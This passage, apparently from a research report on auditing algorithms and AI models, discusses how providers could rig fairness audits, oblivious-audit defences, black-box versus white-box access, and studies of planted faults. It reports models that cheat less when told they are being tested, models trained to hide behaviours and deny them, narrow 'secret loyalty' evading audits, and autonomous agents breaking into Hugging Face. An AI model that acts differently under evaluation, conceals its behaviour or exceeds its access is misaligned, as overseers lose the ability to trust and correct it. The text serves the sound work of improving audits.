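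Meta told the editor of *Science*, which published the study, that it had been forthcoming about the measures, according to Courthouse News' *Researchers question claim about Facebook news algorithm curbing election misinformation*. The project's independent observer, Michael Wagner, said Facebook had announced the changes publicly but the researchers had not discussed them widely. The researchers replied that their results concerned the ranking in use at the time, and that their paper had acknowledged this limit. Bagchi and colleagues do not claim that Meta made the changes to influence the study. Ordinary users also got the stricter ranking, so the researchers saw what users saw that autumn, but it would be a mistake to assume that users saw the same thing at other times.

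In 2021 Facebook admitted that an earlier version of the data Bagchi and colleagues used had left out US users with no detectable political leaning, about half of Facebook's American users. Dozens of papers had relied on the faulty version, according to Slashdot's *Facebook Admits It Sent Misinformation Researchers Flawed Data*. Allen, Mobius and colleagues (2022) repeated their own analysis with the corrected data in *Addendum to: Research note: Examining potential bias in large-scale censored data*, and the estimated share of clicks that went to fake news fell from 10% to 7%. The error had therefore made Facebook look worse than it was, which suggests an accident rather than an attempt to mislead.

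A third case, outside these collaborations and harder to excuse, involves Meta's public Ad Library, where anyone can search the advertisements on its platforms. Reuters' *Meta created 'playbook' to fend off pressure to crack down on scammers* (2026) describes internal documents about Japanese regulators who used the library to check for scams. Meta staff identified the most common search terms, ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted the advertisements that looked fraudulent. The documents describe the aim as making such content "not findable" for "regulators, investigators and journalists". A Meta spokesperson said this was not misleading, because the company had removed the advertisements from its platforms as well as from the library.

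Even if that is right, the searches stopped being a fair sample. Suppose 10,000 scam advertisements are running and the regulators' searches would find 500 of them. If the company deletes those 500, the regulators' searches will find none, even though the total has fallen by only 5%.

### A fairness test and an honesty test

*Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) models an audit of a platform that may give auditors different answers from those it gives users. Suppose the platform runs a filter that either publishes or blocks each comment. The auditor sends the platform an audit set, a list of comments from two groups of people. The platform knows this is an audit, sees the whole list at once and returns an answer for each comment.

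The auditor then applies two tests. The fairness test uses a measure called demographic parity:

gap = share of group A's comments published − share of group B's comments published

The platform passes if the gap is close enough to zero. The honesty test checks whether an honest platform might have given the same answers. The auditor can't see what users get, so this test has to rely on the auditor's prior, which is what the auditor already knows about how an honest system would answer. Formally, the prior is the set of models the auditor could reasonably expect for the task. An auditor might base it on a public collection of labelled comments.

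Garcia Bourrée and colleagues prove that an auditor's prior gives no protection against manipulated answers if the platform knows it. An audit is worthwhile only if at least one model the auditor considers plausible is fair, since otherwise the auditor would know the result in advance. A platform that knows the prior can return that model's answers, however unfair its real filter is.

The theorem shows what a dishonest platform could do and isn't evidence that any platform has done it. But providers can obtain many of the reference standards used in earlier audits. The ToxiGen hate-speech dataset and PolitiFact's verdicts are public, and NewsGuard sells its ratings to AI companies. Good agreement with these sources therefore doesn't show by itself that users get equally good judgements.

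### Why private examples help

An auditor can instead collect labelled comments and keep them private. The auditor then tests the platform's honesty by counting how often its answers disagree with the labels. A platform that alters its answers can't be sure which changes will conflict with labels it hasn't seen.

In an invented audit of 1,000 comments, 500 from each group, an honest copy of the filter would publish 70% of one group's comments and 60% of the other's, and its decisions would differ from the auditor's labels on 150 comments. The platform would have to alter at least 50 answers to close the gap. If those answers were as accurate as the rest, about 42 or 43 would change from right to wrong and seven or eight from wrong to right. Errors would rise to about 185, or 18.5%, which would alert an auditor who tolerates an error rate of 17% but not one who tolerates 20%.

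The threshold therefore matters, and it depends on how hard the task is. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues set it at the error rate of the best model they could train, and simulated audits of 100 to 5,000 examples. When the task was to detect whether a person in a photograph was smiling, the amount of unfairness a platform could hide fell to zero as the audit grew. In the other three settings they plotted, which included predicting whether someone had a job, a platform could hide some unfairness at every audit size.

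Judging an article's reliability is probably closer to the harder tasks. People often disagree about it, so the auditor has to tolerate more disagreement with the labels. A stricter threshold could also wrongly flag an honest platform with a mediocre filter. The theory rules out such false accusations only on the assumption that an honest platform always falls within the prior.

Private labels also don't help if they show no gap between the groups. Making the platform's answers fairer then doesn't move them away from the labels, so the altered answers don't look suspicious. In the mathematical model, the chance of detection in that case is zero.

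### Hiding the queries from the provider

In August 2026, Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, proposed hiding which queries count. The audit has three steps:

- The auditor and the provider agree on a large candidate set of inputs.
- The provider answers all of them and commits to its answers, so that it can't change them later.
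- The auditor draws a random sample and retrieves only those answers, using private information retrieval, a cryptographic method for fetching entries from a database without revealing which ones.

When a provider knows the audit set, a few altered answers can be enough. With 400 queries split equally between two groups, two changes can hide one percentage point of unfairness. When the provider doesn't know the sample, it has to alter answers across the whole candidate set. It also needs a safety margin, because a random sample may show a larger gap than the full set does. Godinot and colleagues prove that the following number of changes is enough to pass with a chosen probability:

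changes = (gap − permitted gap + safety margin) × size of the smaller group in the candidate set

They then calculated how likely an auditor with 50 private labelled examples would be to catch a provider that hid at least half of its unfairness. The table gives three of their seven comparisons. The first figure in each pair is for a provider that knows the queries, and the second is for one that doesn't.

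| Data | Original gap | Altered answers | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, by race | 16.4 points | 39 / 156 | 67.9% / 90.0% |
| Credit card defaults, by gender | 2.8 points | 38 / 152 | 20.2% / 36.4% |
| Hate speech on Twitter, by language | 0.8 points | 7 / 26 | 1.5% / 2.8% |

Hiding the queries roughly doubled the chance of detection for the credit card and hate-speech data, but the increase would be smaller against a provider that accepted a higher risk of failing the audit. The chance of detection depends on the share of answers the provider alters. That share doubled because the calculation has the provider remove the whole gap to be safe, although the audit required it to remove only half. The candidate sets were twice the size of the audit sets, but this alone would double the number of altered answers without changing their share. The formula also gives a number of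 changes that is enough to pass, which may be more than the minimum.

The number of private examples mattered more. With hidden queries, the chance of detection for COMPAS by race rose from 20.5% with five examples to 90.0% with 50. For hate speech, even 50 examples barely helped, because the gap was small and the smaller group made up only 8% of the data.

The provider has to agree on the candidate set, answer every item and run the cryptographic software, so the method suits a regulator that can compel it to take part. The computing requirements are modest, and retrieval took less than four seconds even from an eight-gigabyte database. But the provider still knows the candidate set and could give special answers for every item in it. An auditor can guard against this by getting labels for some of the private examples from the provider's public service and comparing them with the audited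 answers.

### What carries over to rankings and scores

Most of this theory concerns fairness in yes-or-no decisions, but many of the systems in earlier audits rank or score. The theorem about known priors applies equally to scores out of 100 or pages of search results, because its proof requires only a set of answers that would pass both tests and a platform that knows what the tests are.

The calculations about altered answers need more work before they apply to scores. Godinot and colleagues expect their method to extend to numerical outputs if the auditor can work out how far one altered answer could move the result. For an average of 200 scores between 0 and 100, that limit is half a point. But a score, unlike a yes-or-no answer, can be slightly wrong, and LLM judges' scores vary between runs anyway. An honesty test for scores would therefore have to check whether the average shift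 is larger than this noise would produce, instead of counting wrong answers.

Rankings are even harder to audit, because an item's position depends on the other items and often on the user. An auditor could fix the query and the pages and ask whether the engine places page A above page B, a yes-or-no question. But moving one page changes its order relative to many others, so the auditor can't treat the pairs as separate answers. A personalised feed may have no stable answer for the provider to commit to.

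Flaws planted in papers fit the theory better because the auditor knows where they are and can use them as private labelled examples, as long as nobody publishes them. A published set of flawed papers is a prior that the provider can also know.

### How exposed each design is

| Design | What the provider can recognise | Other risks |
|---|---|---|
| Announced test through an official interface | The auditor, the timing and usually the queries | The interface may differ from the public service |
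| Covert accounts and searches | Nothing, unless its detection systems flag them | Bans and unusual behaviour can bias the results |
| Real users' screens, recorded by a browser extension | No test queries, though it may detect the extension | Volunteers may be unrepresentative |
| Real users' records, supplied by the company | No test queries, but it prepares the records | Records may be incomplete |

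A provider is less able to treat covert accounts differently than announced tests, but an auditor can't be sure that the accounts have gone undetected. TikTok banned 20 accounts during and after the repeat audit, so the researchers knew that it had found them. If a platform recognised an account and quietly treated it differently, they might never find out. Company records can also be misleading without any attempt to deceive, as when TikTok's records left out likes that the same accounts had made on its website.

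An auditor can test whether a provider treats auditors like other users by sending the same queries through an official interface and through ordinary accounts that don't identify the auditor. The auditor then compares the answers and subtracts the variation expected from repeating a query. A remaining difference doesn't necessarily mean the provider is dishonest. In Popov's filename test, for example, the same label raised a Claude model's score through one route and lowered it through another. If the two routes give the same results, the auditor can have more confidence in both, though a provider that recognised the auditor on both could still mislead.

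Several auditors can also pool results from queries that each keeps private. Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing*, assume that a provider can't tell these queries from normal traffic. The weak point is then the auditors, since one might secretly work for the provider. In a simulation with 20 honest auditors and simple pooling, two dishonest ones were enough to make an unfair model look fair. The proposed defence gives less weight to auditors whose reports are inconsistent from round to round. With it, no very or moderately unfair model passed as fair even when 49% of the auditors were dishonest, provided they didn't coordinate.

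### Models that recognise a test

A language model may behave differently in a test even if its provider treats everyone alike. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. Newer models also recognise tests more often, but this doesn't necessarily change what they do. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) applies this distinction to Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic linked the model's awareness of being tested to a concrete choice in 43% of its audit transcripts, but cheema objects that the company gave little or no estimate of how much the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction.

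*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment that shows how an auditor could measure this. The researcher gave models a task designed to tempt them to cheat, with and without a line stating that it was part of a benchmark. With the line, Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the older Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The researcher calls the results very tentative, and chose the line because it seemed the most revealing of several variations tried earlier. The task did not involve judging quality, but an auditor could add a similar line to an LLM judge's prompt and check whether the judge catches more planted flaws.

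## Whether black-box access is enough to diagnose misaligned judgement

Whether black-box access is enough depends on what the auditor wants to know. Queries alone are often enough to show that a system makes a particular kind of mistake. They can only partly explain why it does so, and they can't completely rule out other serious mistakes.

Suppose an auditor rewrites 60 articles in a more confident tone, and a news ranker moves them up further than it moves matched paraphrases. The auditor has detected a fault, and that finding would stand whatever anyone later learned about the ranker's inner workings. But the rankings would look much the same whether the engineers had trained the ranker on readers' trust ratings, added a bonus for certain phrases by hand, or put a separate filter in front of the ranker that marks down hedged articles. Each cause needs a different repair. The ranker may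 also have faults the auditor hasn't tested for, such as misjudging every report from one country.

### The case against relying on queries

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access is insufficient for a rigorous audit, partly because AI systems accept far more possible inputs than anyone can test, so auditors have to guess which ones matter. Ordinary test sets have missed failures such as backdoors, which are hidden responses to a particular trigger. This is a strong reason to doubt that black-box testing can show a system has no faults, but a weak reason to doubt that it can find one, because a single well-chosen set of inputs can show that a fault exists.

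Black-box access also prevents auditors from studying a system's parts separately. If an AI answer cites a poor page, the search step may have missed better pages, or the model may have passed over them. Auditors can get around this only if they can swap the parts, as researchers did when they connected the same DeepSeek model to two search tools, and users of a finished product usually can't do that.

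Casper and colleagues also argue that the auditor's choice of tests shapes the results. Earlier audits support this. Google's AI Overviews appeared for 84% of the queries in one and 13.7% in another. But an auditor with white-box access also has to choose inputs. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained small neural networks to recognise lies from the internal activations of four language models. With full access and the most data, these detectors had an average AUC of 99% on the kind of lie they were trained on, but only 67% on other kinds (guessing would get 50%). More access worsened some results on other kinds of lie, possibly because the detectors learned details specific to their training examples.

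The remaining premise is that black-box explanations are unreliable. Auditors often explain a decision by changing the input and observing how the output changes, but Casper and colleagues cite evidence that many such techniques fail to identify what caused the decision. Language models' own explanations of their decisions are also often unfaithful. This is a reason to distrust the explanation DeepSeek Reasoner gave for its 0% rating of a statement about Taiwan, though it doesn't cast doubt on the rating itself. Comparing a controlled edit with a matched paraphrase avoids much of this problem. The comparison can show that a change of tone raises an article's rank, but not how the ranker came to respond to tone.

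Casper and colleagues illustrate what white-box access could add with the example of a chatbot that may adapt its answers to a user's politics. With only query access, an auditor has to collect answers and look for signs of pandering. White-box access would let the auditor test whether a classifier can predict from the chatbot's activations if the user is conservative or liberal. If the classifier can't, the chatbot is unlikely to be adapting to the user's politics.

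The same test would be less informative for the news ranker. A model that reads articles probably represents their tone somewhere, and finding that signal wouldn't show that the ranker uses it. To find out, the auditor would have to alter the signal and see whether the scores changed. If the classifier found no signal, it might have been too weak to detect it. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that these methods are imperfect.

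### The case for queries as a minimum

Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, compare black-box access with access to the training data, a description of the training procedure, or the system's design without its weights. None of these alternatives determines how the finished system behaves, because the same data and design can produce models that differ in accuracy and fairness. Querying the trained model provides direct evidence about the system people use, so Cen and Alur conclude that every auditor needs at least black-box access.

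A recent investigation shows what auditors lose when they cannot query a model. After autonomous OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices, a level of access most outsiders never get. But according to Goyal, Cen and Ho, the researchers had to keep to seven agreed questions, OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, and they could not query the main model involved to test its behaviour themselves.

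Queries also let the auditor pose situations that haven't yet arisen and reuse the same test after the company replaces its model, without requiring the company to reveal its trade secrets. Vadlamani and colleagues add that outside researchers and users often see behaviour that doesn't appear in controlled tests. This matters a great deal for a search engine, because a copy of the ranking model wouldn't include the web pages, settings and filters that determine today's results.

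Black-box results may not reflect how a system behaves in practice, because a provider may alter its answers for auditors and an official interface may differ from the public website. Cen and Alur therefore go too far when they say that black-box results are guaranteed to reflect that behaviour.

The two papers disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Casper and colleagues consider queries useful, and Cen and Alur accept that queries aren't always enough, since auditors can't learn from them what developers intended or whether the developers followed good practice. They differ mostly over how much further access auditors should normally get. Casper and colleagues want white-box and outside-the-box access whenever an audit calls for close scrutiny. Cen and Alur think access to the whole development process is often unnecessary, because an audit that works across many systems can't be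 tailored to each one.

### Two rankers that pass the same audit

A black-box audit can miss a fault that a better query can find. In an invented example, one news ranker orders articles by reliability alone and another by confident tone alone. The auditor submits articles 1 to 5 below, which reporters and fact-checkers have scored from 0 to 10 on both qualities.

| Article | Reliability | Confident tone |
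|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 8 |
| 2 | 7 | 7 |
| 3 | 6 | 5 |
| 4 | 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 2 | 1 |
| 6, careful but hedged | 8 | 2 |
| 7, baseless but confident | 1 | 9 |

Both rankers put articles 1 to 5 in the same order as the fact-checkers, so testing a thousand more articles like these wouldn't reveal that one of the rankers is judging tone. Articles 6 and 7 do reveal it, because the reliability ranker places article 6 above article 7 and the tone ranker reverses them.

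This pair is less informative if the ranker mixes the two qualities, as a real one might. Under the formula from the start of the report, ignoring chance, article 6 scores 8*a* + 2*b* and article 7 scores *a* + 9*b*, so article 6 comes first whenever *a* is greater than *b*. A ranker that weights reliability at 0.6 and tone at 0.4 would score them 5.6 and 4.2 and pass the test, despite relying heavily on tone.

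The most informative query therefore keeps reliability fixed. The auditor rewrites article 6 to raise its confidence score to 9. The two versions' scores then differ by 7*b*, so any positive *b* puts the confident version ahead, while the reliability ranker leaves them tied. If the system shows only the order of articles and not their scores, the auditor can repeat the comparison on many articles and check whether the confident version comes first more often than expected by chance.

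This result would rule out the pure reliability ranker, but it wouldn't fully explain the fault. The rewrite might also have shortened the sentences, and a ranker that rewards short sentences would respond in the same way. The auditor could test this by shortening sentences without changing their tone. New queries can only separate explanations that the auditor has thought of and that predict different rankings. The hand-written bonus and the trust ratings might produce the same ranking for every article, and then no query could separate them.

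Cen and Alur recommend choosing queries based on earlier answers, which makes an audit more likely to detect a real fault at a given rate of false alarms. For the news ranker, the auditor could search a large archive for the articles on which the remaining explanations' predictions differ most.

### What a clean audit rules out

Finding no faults also provides some evidence. Suppose an auditor draws *n* articles at random from those the ranker really handles, and a reliable check finds that it misjudged none of them. If *p* is the ranker's true failure rate, the probability of this result is:

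probability of no failures = (1 − *p*)ⁿ

Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives the upper limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or about 3 ÷ *n*

| Articles with no failures | Upper limit on the failure rate | Failures per million articles at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 29,500 |
| 300 | 0.99% | 9,900 |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 |

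The limit applies to the average, so failures can still be concentrated in a small part of the material. If 1% of articles are about one country and the ranker misjudges all of them, a random sample of 300 articles has about a 5% chance of including none of them. To get a limit of roughly 1% for each of 100 topics, the auditor would need 300 articles per topic, or 30,000 in all.

Rare behaviour is also easy to miss. Google's warning about low-quality results appeared for 0.021% of the queries in the first wave of an earlier audit. Someone who tried 300 of those queries at random would have had about a 94% chance of missing it. Lamerton and Roger found in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) that narrow, rarely triggered behaviour can escape auditors who do not know what to look for.

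The calculation assumes that the queries are a random sample that resembles real use, that the check recognises every failure, and that the ranker doesn't change or respond differently to the auditor. An auditor therefore can't calculate this limit from queries picked because they seem likely to expose a fault. Casper and colleagues note that a finite number of queries can't guarantee anything about a black-box system without further assumptions. With these assumptions, the auditor can put an upper limit on how often the ranker fails but can't show that it never does.

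The choice of hypothesis affects what a clean audit can establish. New York City's Local Law 144 requires annual bias audits of automated hiring tools, and the city's rules call for enough data to make an audit "statistically significant". Cen and Alur point out that if the auditor presumes that a tool complies, a significant result can only show that it doesn't. If the auditor instead presumes a fault, a clean audit can count as evidence of compliance. In the news example, 299 articles without a failure would be enough to reject the hypothesis that the ranker fails at least 1% of the time. Presuming a fault also gives the company a reason to supply data, because the presumption stands unless there is evidence against it.

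White-box access can't yet provide complete assurance either. An auditor who understood everything a model computes could in principle show that no input triggers a particular fault. Casper and colleagues cite such analyses for simple tasks but describe extending them to larger problems as an open challenge.

### Tests in which the truth was known

Researchers can compare kinds of access by planting a fault in a model and seeing whether an auditor finds it. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They also trained the models not to admit to the behaviour. An AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 then investigated each model and made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, succeeding if any guess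 was right.

With ordinary chat, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. Each of three black-box tools, in which a helper model wrote many varied prompts, raised the rate, to 58.0%, 53.2% and 51.6%. No tool that read or altered the model's activations did as well. One of these tools, which pushed the model towards honesty, lowered the rate to 22.3%, partly because the model's answers then included admissions of faults it didn't have.

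The agent sometimes failed to use helpful evidence in the activations. In a model that faked solutions to impossible coding problems, one tool found a signal related to competitive programming, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code. A more capable investigator might get more from the same tool. The result is therefore good evidence of what this agent could do with each tool, but weaker evidence of how much white-box access could reveal.

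The results also depended on how the models had learned their behaviour. The best tool prompted a model to continue a piece of raw text. It succeeded in more than 80% of runs on models that had learned their behaviour from documents, which resemble raw text. On models that had learned from example conversations and received the stronger training against confessing, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

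*Eliciting secret knowledge from language models* (2025) gave auditors a narrower task, which was to uncover a secret that a model acted on but denied knowing, such as the user's gender or a word it must not say. In the first version of the study, black-box methods worked best in two of three settings and white-box methods in the third. The researchers later found that white-box methods had looked unrealistically good in the forbidden-word setting because they hadn't mixed unrelated conversations into the training. Once they did, methods in which the auditor writes the start of the model's answer worked best in all three settings.

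In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (November 2026), Liu and Yang tested GPT-6 Astra as an auditor of models that return numbers instead of text. They used records from a large stroke trial to train eight models that predicted patients' outcomes, then made 24 flawed copies. Some copies predicted too low a risk for one group of patients, some reversed the effect of a known risk factor, and others had a sudden jump in risk at an arbitrary value, such as a particular age. GPT-6 Astra audited each of the 32 models three times and wasn't told which had a planted flaw. It could submit data for invented patients and analyse the predictions, but it couldn't see inside the models.

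GPT-6 Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs (96%). A script Liu and Yang wrote to look for these kinds of flaw found all 24. GPT-6 Astra also reported many other problems. Of the 1,089 reports that a program could check, 60% failed a test Liu and Yang had set in advance. Most of the failed reports described something real but small, but 15% of all 1,089 described something the program couldn't find in the model.

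GPT-6 Astra listed at least one problem in 21 of 24 runs on clean models, so a list of problems was almost no evidence that a model had a planted flaw. The order of the list was more useful, because the planted flaw came first in 68 of the 72 runs on flawed models. An auditor can check the first problem with further queries, and on clean models that problem passed the check in only 6 of 24 runs. Black-box access is therefore enough both to suggest a fault and to test the suggestion.

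Access to the weights added little. For the two clean neural networks, GPT-6 Astra's descriptions explained 95.1% of the variation in the networks' predictions when it had the weights and 94.7% when it did not. An earlier study of simulated patients, *Computation, not weight access* (Liu and Yang, 2026), found that being able to run calculations mattered more than seeing the weights. GPT-6 Astra could read planted relationships from the weights of very small networks without running calculations, but it became unreliable at 3,457 weights. When it could run calculations, it found the planted relationship in every run on networks of up to 38,401 weights, whether it could see the weights or only the predictions.

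The value of extra access also depends on the task. Goyal, Cen and Ho estimated how differently small classifiers treated two groups, on a scale from 0 to 1. Access to internal activations typically reduced the error by 0.01 to 0.03, while more queries could reduce it by up to 0.10. This makes sense because the difference is a property of the outputs. Activations helped much more in detecting whether a provider had swapped its real answer for its answer to another query. With only yes-or-no answers, the detectors did no better than guessing, but they had no private labelled examples, which can expose some altered answers.

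### How live feeds and search engines differ

A clinical predictor is an unusually easy system to audit. GPT-6 Astra had a list of all 25 inputs, could set each one, and received an exact number in return. A feed's inputs include a person's history and all the posts it could have shown, most of which the auditor can't see. Its output is only a ranking, which may change between identical requests. Liu and Yang's auditor could also test many invented patients in a single call, whereas a sock puppet account may need days to build up one history.

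The planted flaws were easier to find than many real ones would be. Liu and Yang's instructions named the three kinds of problem to look for, and most of the flaws were large. A typical flaw could change a predicted risk of 50% to 27% or 73%. GPT-6 Astra missed only one flaw, the smallest reversal.

The hidden behaviours in *AuditBench* appeared in a model's own text, and the agent could question the model about them, whereas an auditor can't ask a feed why it showed a post. Some of the black-box tools also required control over how the model's text began or was formatted, which ordinary users of AI answer systems don't have. The 35.5% success rate for ordinary chat is probably a better guide to what most outsiders could do with similar models.

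The results apply best to moderation services and LLM judges, which score any text an auditor submits. None of these tests planted a fault in a live feed or search engine, so they provide little evidence about whether access to model weights would help auditors there. Other kinds of access may matter more for those systems.

### Which access would answer which question

| Question | Most useful additional access | What would remain uncertain |
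|---|---|---|
| Did the ranker pass over better material? | The candidate pool, with each item's score | Which items were better, unless the auditor has a reference standard |
| Did the ranking change, or only the available material? | Dated logs of candidates, settings and results | Why the company made any change |
| Did the system have the wrong target, or fail to meet the right one? | Its objectives and training data | How the finished system behaves |
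| Does the model respond to tone or to something that goes with it? | Weights and activations, with permission to alter them | How it behaves on other kinds of input |
| Did the company already know about the fault? | Internal tests and staff reports | Faults that the company never tested for |

Access to candidate pools could help answer questions that earlier audits left open, such as whether X's ranker favoured toxic posts or drew on a more toxic pool, and whether an AI answer system retrieved a good page but did not use it.

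*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* notes that a business using another company's model may hold its own logs, besides the developer's. If a news site used such a model to rank articles, the site's records would show whether a poor ranking followed from an instruction the site had written.

Facebook's News Feed shows how knowing a system's objectives can help an auditor explain its behaviour. Around 2017, one of the feed's objectives gave reactions such as the angry face five times as much weight as likes. Facebook's data scientists found that posts drawing angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity and low-quality news. According to Cen and Alur, Facebook didn't detect these problems until 2019, and they became public only when a whistleblower disclosed them in 2021. A sock-puppet audit might have shown that the feed amplified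 angry posts, but a document listing the weights would have pointed to a likely cause straight away. The auditor would still have needed to test the live feed to measure the effect.

Internal tests save auditors from repeating work and help them choose new tests. They can also show how a company responded when it found a fault. But a company may have tested only for the problems it expected.

Model weights are harder to obtain than candidate pools or logs, because a leaked copy could let others rebuild the system. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run analyses on the company's servers without being able to copy the model. Auditors could also develop their tests on a mock version and then submit them to run on the real one. Candidate pools and logs can reveal what individual people read and post. A company could reduce that risk by removing account details and giving the auditor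 only the items, their scores and their ranks.
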